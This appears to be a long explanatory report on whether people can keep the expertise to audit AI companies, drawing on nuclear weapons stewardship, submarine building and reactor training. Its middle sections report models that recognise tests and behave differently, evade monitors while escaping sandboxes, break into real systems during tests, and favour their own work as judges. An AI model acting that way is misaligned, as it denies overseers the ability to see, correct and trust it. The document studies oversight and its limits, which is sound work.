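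### Lost, never learned or never known

People who worry about "losing expertise" in AI may mean that experts are losing a skill, that newcomers never acquire it, or that nobody has ever understood something important about the models. Each claim rests on different evidence.

Reading and debugging code is a skill that experts have and may be losing. Selsam has worked on AI for more than 15 years and was one of the early developers of Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs. Someone with that background could almost certainly still read the code. If roon is right that people were reading it one or two model generations ago, most of the skill probably remains, and a test of senior staff now might show little decline. Bainbridge's point about the first supervisors of automated plants applies here, because senior staff also learned by doing the work themselves.

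An engineer who joins an AI company in 2026 may never have to trace a crashed training run by hand. The nearest evidence on how this affects newcomers is Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers who learned a new library with an AI assistant did worst on debugging questions. The remarks by Selsam, roon and the employee who had stopped writing code are less relevant, because all three seem to have learned the work before agents took it over. To detect a decline among newcomers, a company would have to compare recent recruits with earlier ones after the same time in the job, which is possible only if someone tested the earlier recruits at that point.

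Nobody has ever been able to fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that staff should have to explain the design of their work and how their code behaves, but not the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the whole field lacks that knowledge. A telephone company that has lost its 5ESS experts might still hire one out of retirement, but an AI company cannot hire anyone who can fully explain its model, so it has to rely on research to produce that understanding.

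### The signals that auditors use instead

Without a full explanation of a model, auditors rely on outward signs of what it is doing. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how long those signs will last. The study is based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities.

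At present, the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts, is the most informative sign of what the model is doing. A monitor can search this text for evidence of a plan to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. For example, developers could adopt designs in which more of the reasoning happens inside the model and never becomes text.

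Auditors can also watch a model's actions, such as the commands it runs. This works well when a harmful action looks harmful, but less well when each step seems innocent by itself. They can test a model's behaviour before its release, but some models recognise a test and behave differently. Selsam worries most about this, and argues that models will increasingly seem well behaved whether or not they are, so new tests will reveal almost nothing about how they would act without human control. Auditors can also read agents' notes and messages to each other, because today's systems mostly write them in ordinary language. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers that people cannot read.

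UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the study, reports that current methods largely work well on current models but depend on features that developers may change or that may disappear as models improve. The study identified more than 20 ways this could happen. The experts disagreed on important points, including whether designs that reason without text will become dominant and whether monitoring and blocking a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm. Taylor (2026), introducing *Loss of Oversight* in a personal capacity, called today's oversight "pretty decent". The study's forecasts are expert judgements, and interviews cannot show how fast any of these signs is weakening.

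AISI has since begun to measure this in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the features monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One test required models to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

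In another test, researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. The researchers tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The test is good evidence of what the model can do, but not of how often it would do it in ordinary use.

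OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after examining how a model's design and training affect its reasoning. Models that had learned to predict text better were also better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, as were models with certain design changes. Some later stages of training could make models better at controlling what they wrote. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it expects models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. The company relies on monitoring in its own safety arguments, so it had little reason to want this result.

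Developers still have some choice over whether people can understand their models. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes fears that a new design in Astra was a step towards models whose reasoning nobody can read. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

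Losing these signs would leave auditors with less to work with, even if they remained just as skilled. The radar technicians at Oceana were already skilled, but they seem to have repaired parts faster once the squadrons sent them the aircraft's self-test codes. An AI company could employ excellent auditors and still get poor audits if its models stopped producing anything people could read.

### Looking inside the model

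Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, are trying to provide evidence that does not depend on what a model writes or does. According to *Loss of Oversight*, developers have started to use simple interpretability methods in some products. One example is probes, which check a model's internal activity for the pattern that usually accompanies a particular concept. More advanced methods are still experimental, and the study describes them as promising but too immature to make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

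These methods help only if people can interpret what they find inside a model, and the experts disagreed about how much models use concepts that humans lack. Even understanding every part of a system would not be enough to predict how the whole behaves. For example, the 1990 collapse of AT&T's network spread because of how the switches affected one another.

The people responsible for a model also have to understand the findings of interpretability research. Chan and colleagues warn that people may find the results of automated research harder to understand. If agents also take over interpretability research, a company could have an accurate account of how its model works but no staff who can understand it.

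## Can someone audit a system they could not build or repair?

If a company's own staff cannot explain its models, an outside auditor will often have to judge work the auditor could not have done. Some people think auditing requires hands-on skill, because those who have built and repaired a system know about undocumented faults. Others think informed judgement is enough, as it is for peer reviewers and project managers. A newer view is that machines can do most of the checking and people need only understand the results.

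### The case for hands-on skill

Those who want auditors with hands-on skill argue that documents and conversation leave out too much of what practice teaches. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar argument in 1967, when he claimed that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies to experience the world with. By the same reasoning, someone who has never opened a valve will not fully understand how valves fail.

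Technicians' past work supports this view, at least for unexpected faults. Coast Guard technicians found two diodes installed backwards, and ByteDance's engineers ran their own stress tests to find chips that were silently corrupting a training run. An auditor without hands-on experience might not have known where to look. But the people with the most practice on a system usually work for the company that makes or runs it, so few would have both the skill and the independence to audit it.

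### Learning a field by talking about it

Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss and judge it. People gain interactional expertise through long conversation with those who do the work. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the medium of communication in scientific peer review and review committees.

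Collins and Evans test for it with the imitation game, a parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence. A judge questions someone with first-hand experience and someone pretending to have it, then tries to tell them apart. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins on a version in which judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colour normally. Collins attributes this to colour-blind people having spent their lives among others who talk about colour.

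Collins also took the test himself. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, but he could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests. In the first, one physicist set seven questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

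By 2015 Collins had much less contact with the field and wanted to see how far his expertise had faded. This time several groups answered eight new questions, and several groups marked the answers without knowing who wrote them. The maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by specialists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
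|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as they rated each other. The astronomers and astrophysicists scored little better than the social scientists, even though they worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. Years of talking with specialists had helped Collins more than training in physics had helped the astronomers and astrophysicists. This suggests that a good engineer from another field is not automatically a good auditor.

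The marks Collins gave other people are more relevant to auditing than his own score. He gave the specialists 10 to 12 points more than the two other groups, a slightly wider gap than in the specialists' own marking. The social scientists who did not know his work gave everyone about the same marks.

Collins also marked the specialists down for a correct answer. One question asked what noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins expected the answer to be shifts in gravity caused by wind moving the air, the accepted view about ten years earlier. Physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, but Collins didn't know this.

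Passing the test shows that someone can give, and probably recognise, a good answer to a question the field can already answer, but not that they could find an error everyone else has missed. A person who learns a field by talking to its members is likely to pick up their mistakes. The tests were also very small, and none of them asked Collins to find a fault in a detector. One physicist from another specialty, who marked the second test later, gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19.

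Interactional expertise also depends on other people having hands-on skill. As Collins puts it, there would be no language of tennis to learn unless some people could play. An auditor can learn a lot from engineers who work out why training runs crash, but if AI agents do all of that work, the engineers will have less to teach.

Collins had also learned whom to believe. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. The paper looked respectable, and almost 20 years later it passed the automated screening of a physics preprint server. Collins says a short conversation can bring technical knowledge up to date, but learning people's competence and biases takes years. An auditor who is new to an AI company will not know whose reassurances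 to discount.

### What courts do when they cannot judge the substance

Courts have long had to review the decisions of expert agencies without having the same expertise. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that American law coped by making agencies keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Over time, checks on procedure increasingly replaced checks on substance, and judges often ask whether a decision was plausible rather than whether it was correct.

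The procedures have themselves become a burden. Changing one number in an air-quality standard recently took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. AI auditors who cannot judge the substance could likewise end up checking procedure, confirming that a company ran its tests and kept its logs. Such records can also be false, as they were at Texas City.

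Caputo proposes using AI to translate technical material and bring out the assumptions behind a decision, so that generalists can once again review its substance. Their judgment would then depend partly on AI.

### Using AI to judge work beyond people

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work beyond their own abilities. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connects it with the problem of aligning models smarter than people, and examines whether models could do some of the alignment research themselves. Scalable oversight relies on the hope that checking work is easier than doing it. For example, someone who could not have written a program may still be able to confirm a bug once an AI has pointed to the line.

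One method is debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people to choose between two answers to a question about a story they had not read. Two AI models that had read it argued for opposite answers and quoted passages as evidence. The human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without this help. However, the judges lacked only the story, which they could have understood if they had read it. An auditor faced with unfamiliar mathematics might not understand it even after reading it.

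Scalable oversight has succeeded most clearly where someone can define what to look for. For example, the agents that Chen and colleagues used to reduce ten alignment failures had benchmark scores to guide them. AI can also search far more records than people could read, and Anthropic used it this way after its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

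According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

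No team of people could have read that much. But finding four out of four incidents is a small test of the search. Even if those incidents were typical, a method that caught only about half of all incidents would find all four roughly one time in 16. The first pass also looked only for internet access, so it could not have found other kinds of problems. The gap in the original search emerged only during preparation for an outside audit.

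### How well do AI judges judge?

Much of an auditor's work has no score to aim for. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored each one from one to five, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only scores that researchers were strongly confident in. Some disagreements had arisen because one person had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on those pairs at 77%.

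The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, and someone guessing at random would do that well about 4% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested several models, which makes it more likely that one would score this high by chance, so the best score is weak evidence that any of them has good judgement. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

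In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below 50% means little, but there was no sign that better models had better judgement.

One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. People spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and models had little room to reason and no web search. A deeper problem is that the test counts agreement with people as correct. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them, so TASTE can show that a model judges like an expert but not that it judges better.

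AI judges may also favour AI work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The models preferred their own output to better human work. Anthropic had checked a Claude judge and found no general preference for AI suggestions, so the bias may depend on the task or on whether a model is judging its own work. A company should test for this bias before it uses a model to grade that model's own research.

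People can correct some of these errors by reading the cases an AI judge flags. UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage research unprompted, and its AI judge flagged some cases. Staff read them and attributed them all to mistakes by the judge. But reading only the flagged cases can't reveal sabotage that the judge missed.

### What AI monitors miss

Some faults don't show up in the records a monitor reads, however capable the monitor is. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that serves several customers. One customer asks for their delivery address, and the assistant replies with an address. If it belongs to another customer, the assistant has leaked private data, but a single conversation may look the same whether or not the address is correct.

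Xu uses a standard result from statistics to work out the best score that any monitor could achieve from one conversation. The score is the average of two shares, the leaks it blocks and the clean conversations it approves:

best possible score = ½ + ½ × difference between clean and leaky conversations

The difference ranges from zero, when clean and leaky conversations look alike, to one, when they never do. The best possible score for a monitor rises from 50% at zero, the same as guessing, to 100% at one.

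At zero, where nothing could beat guessing, nine AI models did as well as possible. At one, where every leak was as obvious as a blood type given as a delivery address, they averaged only 61%. A 20-line program that checked each answer against a list of valid values scored 100%. When Xu told the models to check whether the value was the right kind of thing, their average rose from 59% to 84%, so they had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it without being told.

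Other leaks can be found only by running the system again with the other customer's data changed and checking whether the answer changes. Models asked to imagine this second run stayed at 50%. Actually running it and giving them a rule for comparing the results raised the average to 90%. An auditor who can only read logs, however skilled, is therefore less likely to find such faults than one who can rerun the system.

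Xu used artificial conversations and fairly old models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models might notice an obvious leak without a hint. But better models can't raise the best possible score, which depends only on the information in the conversation.

Two AI judges also certified all 40 scenarios in an early version of Xu's own test as sound. But in 25 of the 28 scenarios where values could be compared, the other customer's value was larger or later, and a monitor could have used that pattern to guess correctly. A random order would produce an imbalance this large about once in 36,000 tries. Xu fixed the problem by randomly choosing which value belonged to which customer. The fix invalidated three of Xu's findings, but it made it possible to prove that the two cases looked the same.

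### What a machine-checked proof can settle

Machine-checked proofs are the best argument that auditors could manage with less tacit knowledge. Someone states a property of a program in a formal language, and a proof checker verifies that every step in a proof of that property follows fixed rules. An invalid step fails the check, so an auditor can accept a proof from an AI whose opinions they would not trust, even if they have never repaired the software.

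Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude first had to fix bugs in some of the libraries.

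One of these proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they run as a single thread. Ordinary testing could not establish this, because nobody can try every input. But the proof does not show that the programs give correct answers.

Someone must therefore judge whether the property is the one that matters. Suppose a nuclear plant wants a program to list any pressure transmitter that reads more than 1 bar away from its group's average. A developer proves this property:

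every transmitter on the list is more than 1 bar from the average

A program that always produces an empty list satisfies the first property. To rule that out, the developer also proves that every transmitter more than 1 bar from the average is on the list. With readings of 154.9, 155.0, 155.1 and 156.4 bar, a program that satisfies both properties must list only the last transmitter.

But if all four transmitters drift upwards by the same amount, the program lists none of them, exactly as proved. A careful reader with no experience of power plants could have spotted the empty list, but would need to know that transmitters can drift together to spot the second problem. With the proof, an auditor doesn't have to check the program's reasoning, but still has to know how the equipment fails.

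A proof about software also assumes that the processor works. For AI models, the bigger limit is that nobody has fully specified how a model should behave. Proofs are therefore more useful for checking the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox meant to contain it, than for showing that the model is honest.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviews of Anthropic's safety claims are among the best examples of people auditing a leading AI company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that severe, hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

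In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the conclusion could stop holding as soon as a more capable model arrives.

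A reviewer can see which claim an argument depends on, or that the evidence for another claim is thin, without being able to train a leading model. Informed judgement was therefore enough for an important part of this audit. The reviewers also needed access to the internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who did not know AI monitoring well might have read the same examples and seen nothing wrong.

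The reviewers worked from a written report and did not inspect the underlying records or test the models for this review, so they could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion but not whether it was complete. METR's staff design and run their own tests of AI models, which gives them some contributory expertise, at least in testing. The review therefore does not show that people who had only talked to researchers would have done as well.

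METR's access has varied. For a pilot review in 2025, it received an unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers, and it interviewed key employees. For its reviews published in November 2026, it saw extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

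Better access did not settle every question. When METR separately assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. More hands-on skill might not have helped, since Anthropic's researchers already had plenty.

### Who checks the checker?

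Most people on all sides would accept a machine-checked proof of the right property, or an AI that picks out suspicious transcripts for a person to read. They disagree more about how independent a checker must be. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are AI models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The researchers made one model fixated on Italian food and another on military submarines, then trained an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 models trained to keep a secret word.

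This is an AI version of common-cause failure. A checker built from an unrelated model would avoid that blind spot, though models trained on similar data may share others.

Human auditors can also be too close to the companies whose systems they audit. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

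METR has publicly criticised Anthropic despite its ties to the company. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But readers cannot tell whether an auditor with weaker ties would have been harsher, and they cannot easily check METR's work when the evidence is confidential. Requiring auditors to have hands-on skill could make such ties more common, because many of the people who have trained leading models have worked for the companies being audited.

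The case for hands-on skill is stronger for faults nobody has listed. In Xu's experiments, a monitor that compared only the requested piece of information across two runs caught 99.7% of leaks in that piece but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. A monitor that looked for any difference caught 90% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 76% of clean responses, so someone had to decide which differences mattered. Practice at repairing such systems is one way to learn that, though there is little evidence on how much better auditors with this practice would be than others.

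Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. If so, neither a skilled engineer nor an AI judge has an agreed standard to apply. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that others can help develop a standard.

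Every check relies on something the checker takes on trust. A plant's test gauge is traceable to a national standard, and a machine-checked proof relies on a fairly small program that experts can inspect. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment of Anthropic's own models, and METR's staff can check that review. After that, the only remaining check is the judgement of other researchers, and those who took part in TASTE hardly agreed at all until they had talked to each other.

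## How have institutions preserved expertise that is rarely used?

If auditors need hands-on skill, someone has to preserve that skill while machines do the work through which people used to learn it. Other institutions have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, submarines, reactor emergencies, navigation by the stars and hand forging. They have relied on different mixtures of real work, exercises, records and money, and some lost a skill and had to rebuild it.

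### Designing weapons without exploding them

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992, but it still employs people to judge whether its warheads would work. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this judgement rests partly on tacit knowledge. If design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work even if it had kept the documents.

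A study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers said that their computer programs left out some of the physics, and that a prediction was "pretty good" if the weapon's measured power came within 25% of it. Knowing when to trust the programs took judgement, which the designers had learned from senior colleagues and from tests that proved them wrong. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish training. One designer had tried and failed to put this knowledge into a classified textbook.

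Attempts to copy the atomic bomb also suggest that written descriptions can't fully replace tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to its spies, yet it took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain took five years, although some of its scientists had worked on the original. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, so a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only cause of these delays.

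An earlier pause in American testing, from 1958 to 1961, is better evidence of how stopping tests affects judgement. Some senior staff left, and the remaining designers came to trust their programs more, even though they could no longer check them against tests. When testing resumed, they discovered that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

Some designers were resisting a permanent test ban, which gave them a reason to stress the importance of their own judgement. MacKenzie also concedes that later programmes benefit from knowing that the task is possible, that other industries teach some of the same skills, and that a crude weapon might require less skill. So the study makes a strong case that knowledge would be lost, but a weaker one that the loss would be hard to reverse.

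### Stewardship, and then design practice

Congress ordered a programme called stockpile stewardship to replace explosive tests. Throughout the year, staff take weapons apart to look for ageing, replace worn parts, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and compare the results with simulations. The laboratory directors give the government a formal judgement of the weapons annually. Refurbishing old warheads alone cost taxpayers about $2.1 billion from 2003 to 2008, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

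The main evidence that stewardship works is that the laboratory directors still judge explosive tests unnecessary. But the directors are judging their own laboratories' work, and nobody can run the test that would most clearly prove them wrong. MacKenzie quotes a participant in a 1993 discussion at Los Alamos who worried that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons".

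Refurbishment also gives people little practice in designing new warheads. John Richter had 42 warheads to his credit when he retired from Los Alamos, according to Fialka's Wall Street Journal article *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*. China had built and tested 45 by then. Nobody who joined the lab after 1992 could gain that kind of experience.

Congress later added a programme to address this problem. The U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program* requires the Secretary of Energy to "continually exercise all capabilities required" to design, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons. It also aims to pass direct experience from one generation of designers to the next. An older version of the Code called for staff to demonstrate these abilities "periodically", for example with prototypes and flight tests, but the current version uses the word "continually".

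The change of wording does not show how much practice designers get. Scheber (2025), writing for an American defence think tank, argues that refurbishing warheads still uses only a few critical skills at a time, that other skills have atrophied, and that the laboratories need prototypes or new warheads to train people on. This argument also supports building more weapons, so readers who oppose them will want better evidence that skills have atrophied.

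Much of the real work has now resumed. Hruby (2024), then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons programme, said the agency had delivered more than 200 modernised weapons in a year, the most since the end of the Cold War. The plans in NNSA (2024) include a new warhead, the W93, and production of at least 80 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, each year. The country's main pit factory stopped production in 1989, and restarting has been slow. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the new production, notes that Los Alamos once expected to be ready to make 30 pits a year by 2026. The laboratory's preparations will now last until at least 2032.

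### Fogbank

The best-documented loss of expertise in the US nuclear weapons programme concerns Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 submarine missile warhead. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76 and found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant had survived.

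NNSA recognised the danger and planned to build a new factory two years before it needed the material, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute. But the factory opened a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The agency stopped funding the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other warheads and resumed only in 2004. It also dropped the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests and NNSA was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

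In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank had problems. NNSA made the material a priority for its laboratories and factories, but still missed its September deadline and finished the first refurbished warhead a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby. Part of the standby money went on maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble. In June 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote that the Navy had apparently not yet received any refurbished warheads.

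Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, a column in a programmers' magazine, traces the trouble to modern cleaning processes, which removed an impurity that Fogbank needed from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so the problem went beyond lost paperwork. They had made good material because their ingredients happened to contain the impurity, much as some of Collins's laser builders had got a crucial detail right without knowing it.

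Better records would therefore have saved time but might not have mentioned the impurity, and a retired expert might not have mentioned it either. Continuous production would have helped more. A changed ingredient could still have spoiled a batch, but a crew that had made good material the month before would have known roughly what had changed.

### The gap before the Astute submarines

Britain built 26 nuclear-powered submarines in the three decades after its first entered service in 1963, or about one every 14 months. Designers and craftsmen moved from one boat to the next and taught their successors. Then the Cold War ended and orders largely stopped. When detailed design of the Astute class began in 1997, almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class, according to RAND, an American research organisation that reviewed the programme for the Ministry of Defence.

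Employment at the Barrow shipyard, where Britain builds its nuclear submarines, fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard built a tanker and amphibious ships when it lacked submarine work. This kept some designers employed, but surface ships are much simpler than submarines, and those designers were still working on them when they were needed for the Astute submarine program. Many suppliers had also left the industry.

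The ministry, which was the customer, lost skill as well. To save money, it handed responsibility for the design to a contractor that had never designed a submarine and cut its own staff at the yard from about 50 to four, an approach it called "eyes on, hands off". For several years the ministry had little idea how far behind the work was. The contract also rewarded the yard for installing pipes and cables, so workers put them in before the design was finished and later had to rip them out.

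In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the project, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They helped set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer building methods, and one of them eventually became project director. By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original contract price, and the first boat was 57 months late.

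It is uncertain how much of this came from lost skill. RAND also blames the contract, optimistic assumptions about software, and inflation, some of which would have caused trouble even in a fully staffed yard. But Electric Boat could help only because the United States had kept designing and building submarines, and Britain would have had nobody to ask if the United States had taken the same break.

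Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, advised the ministry to keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen through slack periods, settle its construction schedule early and work with other countries. Arena, Kallimani and colleagues (2008), in *Sustaining Key Skills in the UK Naval Industry*, also emphasised designers and engineers, who are harder to replace than one would expect from their numbers.

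A rough calculation shows why keeping a core of experts could be worth the cost. If the ministry had kept 200 designers and engineers for ten years at £100,000 a year each, it would have spent £200 million. It would have recovered that sum if they had prevented 15% of Astute's cost overrun. But they would have needed submarines to design, if only on paper, to stay in practice.

Britain now plans to avoid gaps by building submarines continuously. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a target of one new submarine every 18 months, close to the Cold War pace. An analyst it quotes says this would require significant investment in people and facilities in Barrow.

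### Examining reactor operators

Reactor operators may never face a serious accident and can't practice on a real one, so their training relies on simulators. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 revealed the weaknesses of those simulators. The operators had trained on one that wasn't programmed to reproduce such an accident. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. One gauge suggested that there was too much water, so the operators cut the emergency supply, and about half the reactor's core melted.

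American rules have since become much stricter. To get a licence from the NRC, an operator must pass a written examination and an operating test, part of it in a simulated control room. The licence lasts six years, and each plant must keep testing its operators through a requalification programme. The programme runs in cycles of no more than two years, with a written examination in every cycle and an operating test every year. Crews face equipment failures in the simulator while examiners watch how they diagnose the failures, use procedures and talk to each other.

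Operators also need recent experience of the real plant. To keep a licence active, they must normally work at least five 12-hour shifts or seven eight-hour shifts every three months. Those who fall short have to work 40 hours under supervision before they can take charge again. These shifts teach operators how the plant normally behaves, which usefully complements simulator training for emergencies.

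The plant's owner pays for the simulator, the instructors and the operators' time. Many plants employ an extra crew so that one can always be in training, and each crew often trains one week in six. The NRC inspects the training programme, which makes it harder for the owner to lower the standard when money is short.

It is much harder to show that all this prevents accidents. American reactors have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than they did in the early 1980s, but equipment and maintenance also improved over that period. The examinations show that crews can handle the failures the examiners chose. As with the airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested, those results may be a poor guide to how crews would handle other failures.

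The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan shows the danger of operators having no experience with rarely used equipment. One reactor had a backup cooling device that could work without pumps, but none of the operators on duty had ever seen it run. After the tsunami cut the power, managers believed for hours that the device was cooling the reactor when it had almost stopped. The operators had also lost most of their instruments, so practice with the device might not have saved the reactor, but it would have given them a better chance of noticing the failure.

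### Navigating by the stars and forging by hand

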